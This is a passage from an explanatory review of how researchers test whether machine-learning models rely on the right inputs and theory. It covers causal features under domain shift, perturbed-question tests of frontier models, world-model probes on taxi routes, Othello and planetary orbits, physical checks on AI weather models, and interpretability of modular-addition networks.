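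Nastl and Hardt note that their result doesn't contradict the theory. The theorem is that a model using all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other inputs may change in any way. A model built for the worst case can easily do worse than others when changes are mild, and real datasets rarely include all the causes.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, illustrate this with simulated data. Their outcome is

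y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is 1 in training but may change to −1 in the new domain. Suppose there is a single r, independent of x, with b = 1, and that r and the noise both have variance 1. A model with both inputs has a mean squared error of 1 if nothing changes and 5 if the sign flips. A model with x alone has an error of 2 in both cases. Leaving out r is an insurance policy, and on Nastl and Hardt's datasets the insured event mostly didn't happen. (In this equation r helps to produce y, so one could well call it a cause too. The example is really about leaving out unstable inputs.)

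They also re-examined three of the datasets and found that many inputs classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains. Machlanski and colleagues infer that these inputs weren't causal or that something unmeasured was interfering. That may be right, but it makes the causal view hard to refute, because any input that turns out to be unstable can be removed from the list of causes afterwards, whereas a developer has to choose the list beforehand.

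Another reply, *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025), focuses mainly on unmeasured influences. If a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, and differs between places, even a true cause can mislead. In one simulation, the outcome rises with the input in every place, yet a model fitted to the pooled data learns that it falls. Extra inputs help when they carry information about the hidden factor, whether or not they are causes. In the paper's own experiments, boosted trees were right 69.9% of the time on new domains with the strict causal inputs, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all inputs. Nearly all the gain came from the arguably causal inputs, so the strict lists had probably left out real causes.

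Using only causes as inputs therefore fails as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary tables of data, and neither reply offers a real dataset of this kind where it works. But there is a reason besides accuracy to check which inputs a model uses. Nastl and Hardt count health insurance among the inputs that diabetes affects, since people who know they are ill have more reason to buy it. Including insurance may well improve accuracy in every domain they tried, but a programme to find people with undiagnosed diabetes shouldn't use a model that treats having no insurance as a sign of health.

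Domain theory doesn't limit a model to causes either. Doctors diagnose illnesses from symptoms, which are effects, and a model that does the same matches medical practice. The test is whether the relation will hold where the model is used. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, which is the asthma problem again. A model can fail badly when a shortcut reverses. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), models trained in the ordinary way on clinical data with an extreme artificial shortcut did worse than chance once the shortcut reversed. Methods designed to prevent this helped, but the results were still poor.

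### Altered questions for frontier systems

With a language model, the tester edits the question. Some edits, such as changing a patient's name, shouldn't affect the answer, while others should. If a medical question depends on an X-ray, the tester can remove the X-ray or replace it with another patient's. A model that still picks the original diagnosis wasn't relying on the X-ray. The text may give the answer away, or the model may have seen the question in training. Either way, its score on the original question overstates how well it reads X-rays.

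Removing evidence has exposed shortcuts in language tasks. One standard task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which requires both sentences. Lee and colleagues recall that on popular datasets, earlier models could often answer correctly after seeing only one sentence. Developers later reduced the problem with altered training examples, but only after people had found it by trial and error.

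*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on close variants of easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout. These changes may alter the right answer but not the task. Each model tried every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four attempts at each question in a family, 16 in all, are all correct.

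The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they answered only 85.8% of questions correctly on all 16 attempts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on all 16. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered only about 70% of questions (0.978¹⁶) correctly on all 16 attempts. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

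Those failures don't seem to come from missing abilities. When one of the 12 best models failed a question in a family, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A small edit that should not have affected the difficulty had made the question harder for that model. But different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant may have been harder to see, despite the checks on equal difficulty. Of all wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong reason.

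The clearest shortcut in the results accounts for about 8% of wrong answers, or under 1% of all attempts. In these cases, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, when the question had changed the crucial detail. An AI model labeled the errors, so the share is approximate, though a second model agreed with it on the main cause of error in 84% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a panel of mostly older models had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often frontier systems fail on easy questions in general. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Human volunteers, who saw only the original questions, were right 90.8% of the time. If someone had that accuracy on each of four variants and their errors were independent, they would get all four right about 68% of the time.

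### What the tester has to know first

Every check in this section required someone to know which inputs ought to matter. For the welfare benefit, Bench-Capon had written the rule. For diabetes, Nastl and Hardt had to consult medical research and still couldn't firmly decide whether obesity counted as a cause. They also tried three algorithms that infer causes from data, but these rarely identified any, and one listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when the causation runs the other way.

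Even when the causes are known, an edited input may describe an impossible case, like some of the loan applicants used to compute a Shapley value. Changing related inputs together makes the case realistic, but then the tester can't tell which change moved the prediction. In the X-ray study, the comparison with random patches shows that editing the letters had more effect than other unnatural edits, but not what the network would have predicted for a real X-ray of the same patient with a different letter.

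Testing every input is feasible only when there are few of them. Steging and colleagues could test all 1,024 cases of Dutch liability law, but the 12 relevant inputs of the welfare benefit allow about 52 billion applicants, and nobody can count the possible questions to a language model. Random sampling gives the familiar bound of 3/n on the share of edits that wrongly change the answer, but only for the kind of edit the tester thought of. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, tried editing the letters because a saliency map had highlighted them. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also intervene on its activations, which may reveal a dependence that doesn't correspond to any obvious part of the input.

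## Testing whether a model has learned a known law

Researchers have tested models on subjects whose structure or rules are completely known, such as a city's street network, a board game or Newtonian gravity. They train a model on examples without giving it the map, rules or law, then check whether its behaviour or activations agree with what was withheld. This lets them measure exactly how well the model matches the truth, which nobody can do for a diabetes model because medicine has no complete theory of how diabetes develops.

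### Taxi routes in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on driving directions. The researchers computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, such as "east, north, north". The training data did not include the map. The models learned to predict the next direction, as an ordinary language model predicts the next word.

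The models seemed to learn the city very well. One trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations, and nearly 100% of its next turns were legal. A linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations, identified the current intersection 91% of the time.

Legal next turns are weak evidence, though, because many places allow the same turn. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

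A stronger test uses the idea of a *state*, meaning everything about the past that affects what can come next. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination. Two routes that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation must be legal after one route but not the other, though it may be many turns long. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the terms used earlier for shortcuts, the state is the legitimate quantity and the route is a stand-in that shouldn't affect the output.

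Vafa and colleagues turned this into two scores. In both, the model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. For *compression*, they took pairs of routes to the same state and counted how often the model accepted the same continuations after both. For *distinction*, they took pairs of routes to different states, found the shortest continuations that were legal only after the first, and counted how many of these the model accepted only after the first.

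They also tested the models on detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the road were closed, and let the model continue. The table shows the results for models trained on three kinds of route.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour per step |
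|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% |
| Shortest under varying traffic | 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% |
| Random wandering | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes contain one. About 30% of the routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail. With a 10% chance per step, only 8% of the model's routes were valid.

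The researchers also drew the street map implied by the wandering model's routes. They used real streets wherever they could and added a false one only when they could not draw a route otherwise. The map still contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether a model with a correct map could have produced something similar through occasional slips, they took correct routes, introduced errors at the model's own rate and drew the map again. This second map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

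The models trained on shortest routes had no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, so their failure on detours isn't very surprising. The wandering model was trained on far more varied routes, and also on about 30 times as many as the shortest-route model. Variety probably mattered more than quantity, because the varying-traffic model was trained on 10 times as many routes as the shortest-route model and did no better. Results were similar for the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games scored well on both measures and coped with replaced moves, while one trained on championship games did neither.

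Language models of the time also failed the test. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fully determined the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 21%. Current frontier systems may do much better.

### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests examine a model on the task it was trained for. But developers often adapt a large model to other tasks by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether a model relies on the right theory when it learns something new.

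A small set of examples never determines the answer for every other input, so a learner has to extrapolate to the rest. The kind of pattern it tends to assume is called its *inductive bias*. For example, someone might think of chess in terms of board positions. If they hear that a series of moves leads to a "good" position, they will assume that the same moves in another order are also good if they produce the same board.

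One of the paper's simpler cases is a marker on a line of five positions. It starts at position 1 and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay (S). The sequences RRL and RSS both end at position 2, while RRS ends at position 3. The test has four steps:

- Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
- Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 sequences with the labels of their final positions.
- Record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
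- Repeat this with 100 different datasets, starting from the original model each time.

If the model has learned to track the position, it should give RRL and RSS the same label every time, whatever that label is. If it has only learned to count moves to the right, it will tend to give RRL and RRS the same label, even though they end in different places.

Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m_D(x) the prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The two scores are

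same-state score = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] when φ(x) = φ(x′),

different-state score = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′).

Both the same-state and different-state scores are necessary, because a model that always predicts 0 gets a perfect same-state score. Two different states receive the same random label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the line of five positions, every network they trained made only legal moves. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for same states and 0.68 for different ones. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

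Many theories concern continuous quantities, for which two predictions are hardly ever exactly equal. The general version of the test therefore measures how well the prediction for one input can be guessed from the prediction for another:

I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))],

where h is a rule for guessing one from the other, ℓ is the error of the guess, and E_D is the average over datasets. In the simplest case, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference. I is then high when two inputs get similar predictions in every dataset. The researchers compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a model that is given the true state. A network that has learned the theory should find the same pairs of inputs similar as the oracle does.

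### A nonsensical law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied this test to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet doesn't move.

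In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r² for two masses at a distance r. The predicted forces for our own solar system were poor. With a larger training set of about 9,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarize the predictions. For one sample of solar systems, it returned

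F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂),

and for another, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. Five samples gave five different formulas. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five when it was applied to an oracle's predictions, so the task was feasible.

The result shows that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not what the network computes instead. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and the formula will be nonsense if the predictions are bad enough, so getting these formulas doesn't establish that the network contains them.

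A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments, along with the value of an unnamed "outcome" at ten of them, and had to predict the outcome at the others. The outcome was the gravitational force. A solver who recognised this could have multiplied a known outcome by the squared distance to get a constant, then divided that constant by the squared distance at every other moment. Most of the models' answers were poor, although Newton's law was surely in the training text of all three. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems, because it covered only five solar systems and the models are now well behind the frontier. But it does show that a model that can state a law may not apply it.

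### The board that a probe can read

Othello is the best-known case of a model that seemed to have learned the theory of its domain. In work from 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and found that a probe could read the state of the board from its activations, although the model had never seen a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could do this if trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

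The inductive bias probe gave a much less favourable result. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games, after which 99.9% of its preferred moves were legal. Its same-state score was 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 of a transformer that had never seen a game before fine-tuning. Its different-state score was 0.62, lower than the other transformer's 0.84.

The model seems to group boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and telling such boards apart is less useful to a model trained only to predict moves. The different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board. It often misplaced some discs, but the resulting board frequently allowed the same moves as the correct one.

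When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained model must have learned something about the board that helped with the new task, even though it didn't treat the board as a state in the strict sense of the test.

These findings are compatible with those from linear probes because the two methods test different things. A successful linear probe shows that the activations contain information about the board. The inductive bias probe shows whether the model relies on the board when it learns a new task from few examples. Neither shows whether the model uses the board to choose its moves. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the moves change.

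### Kepler or Newton

In February 2026, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues) proposed an explanation and a fix for the 2025 transformer's failure on planets. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, like a word in a vocabulary, instead of giving the transformer coordinates as numbers. Each token started with a random list of numbers that did not reflect its position, so the network had to learn from data which intervals were close together.

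Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to check whether the network had learned the coordinate each token represents. They looked for weights w that bring w·E as close as possible to the true coordinate, where E is the token's list of numbers after training. The fit had an R² of about 0.86 on each axis. Each axis runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), so if all intervals count equally, the typical error is about 11 units, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. A network that can't locate a planet more accurately than this has little chance of correctly computing r², the square of the planet's distance from the sun. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the positions could still be stored in a way that a linear probe can't read.

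They made three changes. First, they gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. In a simpler test with tokens, they had found that the share of variation the probe missed followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of tokens. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

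Using plain numbers created a new problem. When the network predicted many steps ahead, each prediction became part of the input for the next, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with tokens.

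The third change was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Newton's theory needs only two positions to predict the next one, provided the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration a(t) caused by the sun's gravity. A network that sees a hundred past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow it round, as Johannes Kepler did in the 17th century.

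Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and used linear probes to look for the quantities that each theory uses. For Kepler's theory, these were the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that gives its orientation and shape.

| Positions the network can see | Force, as in Newton's theory | Ellipse, as in Kepler's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| 100 | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

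Both networks predict orbits, but apparently by different methods. Outcomes analysis would favour the one that fits ellipses, because it was more accurate over long periods. A hundred noisy positions determine an ellipse well, while small errors in two positions directly affect the next prediction. Kepler's theory is also correct for a single planet orbiting a star, so a validator could say that either network matches domain theory.

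The difference would matter if, for example, a passing star knocked the planet into a new orbit halfway through the hundred observations. No single ellipse fits positions from both orbits, so a Kepler-like network's first predictions after that would be badly wrong. A Newton-like network uses only the last two positions, so it could predict accurately again as soon as the star had gone. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that compute forces would have this kind of advantage.

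Their experiment is also simpler than the one it responds to. Every orbit has one planet, the same time step and a sun of the same mass, so the network could not learn how force depends on mass. The evidence comes from linear probes, not from the fine-tuning test that the 2025 transformer failed. Even the network that seemed to use the other theory reached an R² of about 0.9, so in this setting such a score is weak evidence that a network relies on a quantity. Limiting the network to two positions also builds part of Newton's theory into it, much as requiring a model to conserve water builds in part of hydrology. Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can arrive at forces with this help, but not that it will do so without it.

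### Weather models and the physics of the atmosphere

The atmosphere is a harder case, because its equations are known but nobody can solve them exactly. Since about 2022, neural networks have forecast the weather as well as or better than the best physics-based programs, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Most contain no equations of motion and learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over recent decades that combines observations with a physical model.

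In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four classic experiments on the weather model Pangu-Weather. They held the model at the average weather for a season, made one local change and watched how the effects spread. The effects moved outwards much as physics requires. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local change to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented this.

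In one experiment, researchers lowered the pressure surface over part of the Pacific in the model without changing the initial wind or temperature. Air began to flow towards the low, then turned clockwise over six hours until it ran nearly parallel to the pressure contours, as it should at that latitude because of the earth's rotation. In another experiment, weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below normal. When the researchers removed all the water vapour, a system that had previously grown rapidly now decayed, as it should, because hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour.

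Pangu-Weather passed these causal validity checks on situations very unlike its training data. But Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively, judged the results mostly by their general pattern, and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) measured Pangu-Weather's ordinary forecasts and found that the winds and pressure fields became less consistent with each other the further ahead it forecast.

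### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A model that has learned the physics of storms should be able to forecast one stronger than any it was trained on. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing storms from the training data of the weather model FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data, one without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and one with the same amount of data removed but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starts, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

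All versions of the model were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather, but the one trained without strong storms consistently forecast Category 5 storms as much weaker than they were. The lowest tropical pressure in its training data was 988 hPa, and its forecasts barely fell below 980, while the real storms went below 970. Nothing in its output indicated the error. Another version had the same amount of training data removed but kept the strong storms, and it did nearly as well as the version trained on all the data, so the missing storms caused the failure.

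The researchers also removed strong storms from only one ocean. The resulting models did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms, so they had learned something from storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a follow-up study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, supports the idea that models can learn about a local extreme from similar events in other regions.

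Accuracy and physical consistency turned out to be separate matters. In a real tropical cyclone, above the layer of air near the surface, the wind speed V at distance r from the centre approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is what the circling wind needs to balance it. Neither the full FourCastNet nor the version without strong storms satisfied this within about 200 km of the centre. The full model forecast the storms far better, but its wind and pressure were no more consistent.

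Sun and colleagues tested one early model and expected their result to apply to others. Newer studies make that less certain. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that three learned models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the size of the record. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a perfect forecast of the average would show this pattern. If a day has an equal chance of reaching 38°C or 42°C, the best forecast of the average is 40°C. Judged only on the days that reached 42°C, that forecast is two degrees too low.

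A fairer test uses models that forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these with the leading physics-based system, and the learned models did better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also found that learned models forecast record heat better, and confirmed it with measurements from weather stations. These results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' experiment on FourCastNet, because a record for one place may be ordinary weather elsewhere in the training data, whereas that experiment removed the strong storms everywhere.

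For cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's FGN model predicted the location of about 90% of the 2025 storms in the comparison better than the physics-based system. Its winds were too weak, but stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in the reference data (rank correlation −0.83, against −0.88). Chalumeau and colleagues stress that reproducing a known relation does not establish what mechanism the model has learned. The system described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, whose training data included a dedicated cyclone database, predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models. The weak winds of earlier systems therefore seem to result from their training rather than from a limit on what learned models can do.

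### When the less physical model forecasts better

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained weather models to run backwards and predict yesterday's weather from today's. This should be practically impossible because friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the air, so tiny errors grow rapidly when a physics program runs in reverse. But the learned model made useful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

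Learned models also lack the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances grow rapidly and spread from small scales to large ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast air movements. The models learn the average effect of these movements on large weather systems, but not the rapid growth of errors that the movements cause.

Pangu-Weather has separate versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. Errors in the one-hour version grew in a way much closer to what physics predicts, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Some of this loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps. However, the same trade-off appeared in a small mathematical model of the atmosphere, where networks trained on complete data behaved most like the true system but forecast its large-scale movements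 about seven times worse.

As with the planets, the more accurate model was less like the textbook theory. This makes it harder to say what a weather model should match. The full equations describe every gust, but a forecaster needs only the large-scale weather, which a different set of rules may describe better. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that a learned model is not wrong just because it disagrees with a physics-based program.

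A model can obey a physical law and still be wrong. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports a run of Pangu-Weather for two years without correction, far longer than a normal forecast. The model kept to hydrostatic balance, the law that relates the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature, about as well as the ERA5 data do. But by the second year the air about 1.5 km up was 8.4°C too cold, and the temperature difference between Arctic summer and winter had shrunk from 28.4°C to 5.7°C. The law still held because the whole column of air had cooled together.

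### What these tests require

Every such test needs a theory complete enough to assign a state to each input. Vafa and colleagues could do this for a taxi route or an Othello game because a short program computes the state. No program can do the same for a patient's medical history or a request for legal advice, and experts would disagree about which details belong in the state. People also give frontier systems some tasks with exact rules, such as planning a route or calculating a tax. But an ordinary program can compute the answers to many of these tasks, so a user can check each result directly or use that program instead of the language model.

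The tests also require money and access to the model. The inductive bias probe fine-tunes the model 100 times for a single theory, and Vafa and colleagues couldn't run it on the commercial language models because the companies keep the weights private. Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, each of which took about a week on four processors. Doing the same with a frontier system to see how it performs without some of its training data would be far too expensive for anyone outside the company that built it, and probably for the company too.

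The compression test is the easiest to adapt because it doesn't require access to the weights or a complete theory. Experts only have to agree that two inputs are equivalent, such as two versions of a medical history that give the same facts in a different order. Used this way, the test is one of the altered-question checks described earlier, and a model that gives the same wrong advice for both versions still passes.

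## Working out the full algorithm inside small models

Linear probes can't show whether a network uses the information in its activations, so researchers also change the activations and observe how the output changes. This is the central method of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation in some small networks trained on one precisely defined task. These networks give the clearest evidence on whether a model's steps match those of a theory.

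### Swapping activations between two runs

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and then the third. The suspected algorithm has one intermediate result, S, the sum of the first two numbers. The researcher can test this in four steps:

- Write down the algorithm: S = a + b, and output = S + c.
- Choose the activations that should hold S.
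- Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6, save those activations, and paste them into a run on 1 + 2 + 3.
- Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. Replacing S = 3 with S = 9 should give 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 would support the hypothesis. An output of 15 would suggest that the pasted activations also held the third number, and an output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use those activations for the sum.

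Pasting activations from one run into another is *activation patching*. The effect is often partial, so researchers measure how far the output moves towards its value in the other run:

recovery = (patched − original) / (other run − original).

A value near 1 means the activations carry most of the difference between the two runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that the ratio is hard to interpret when the two runs have similar outputs, because the denominator is then close to zero.

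An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if every such swap changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Trying every swap is usually impossible, so researchers sample pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that turn out as predicted.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied case is modular addition, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but it did poorly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

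Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so adding 9 and 5 means turning 270° and then another 150°, or 420° in total. That is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2.

The network doesn't store an angle as a single number. It stores a position on the circle, given by the cosine and sine of the angle, and combines two positions with the standard formulas

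cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b,

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b.

For 9 and 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°. The last part of the network then scores each possible answer c as cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

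On a single circle of 113 numbers, one step is only about 3.2°, so the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles, on which one step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. On the circle with 14-fold steps, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. But on the other four circles it scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all the circles count equally, this answer's total is 1.4, against 5 for the right answer. A later paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), gives a theoretical account of how training produces such circles from random starting weights.

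### The evidence for the angle account

Nanda and colleagues found signs of the circles in the weights. Of 56 possible circles, only six were noticeable in the numbers that represent the inputs, and later parts of the network used five of them. They looked just before the output for the cosine and sine of the combined angle on each of these five circles. The formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in these ten quantities. The network produces about 1.4 million output scores over all pairs of inputs, and a formula with five adjustable numbers, one per circle, explained 95% of their variation.

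A good fit is still only a correlation, as with a probe. Changing the network gives stronger evidence. The researchers replaced 433 of its 512 hidden units with formulas that each use a single circle. This raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Deleting everything in the output except the components that belong to the five circles lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. When they instead removed the ten cosine and sine quantities from the hidden units' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

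These tests serve the same purpose as swapping activations between runs, but they replace or delete parts of the network instead. If the network had worked in an unrelated way, deleting most of what the account leaves out should have damaged it.

The account also explains the sudden rise in accuracy during training. At each stage, the researchers measured how much the network relied on the five circles by removing them from the output and calculating the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples, much like Block's lookup table. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the angle algorithm, but its results on new pairs hardly changed, so test scores alone would have given no sign of the algorithm for most of the time it was forming. Those results improved only afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

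### Clocks, pizzas and a dispute

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition that wraps round at 59 and concluded that some of them use another method. These networks find the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, halfway out from the centre, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 is 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the network works out which line is closest to the midpoint. The areas around the lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm and the angle-adding method the clock algorithm.

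The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. For example, 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10 have the same midpoint but different answers. Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by deleting all but one circle from trained networks. In a network with constant attention, which always gives both inputs equal weight, accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as expected if the network uses the pizza algorithm. In a standard transformer, which learns how much weight to give each input, the difference between the numbers didn't affect accuracy. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's single-circle output, while the clock formula explained only 75%.

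The constant-attention network made no mistakes when it used all its circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention determines which algorithm a network learns because it can multiply quantities, which the clock algorithm requires, while the pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in clean circles.

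Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined all the units belonging to one circle together, across hundreds of networks. They found the same disc of midpoints in both types of network, including in a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally in practice. Their analysis concerns how the network combines the two numbers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the numbers lie on circles and that the output scores depend on the angle of the sum. The question is not settled, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still treats the clock account as well understood.

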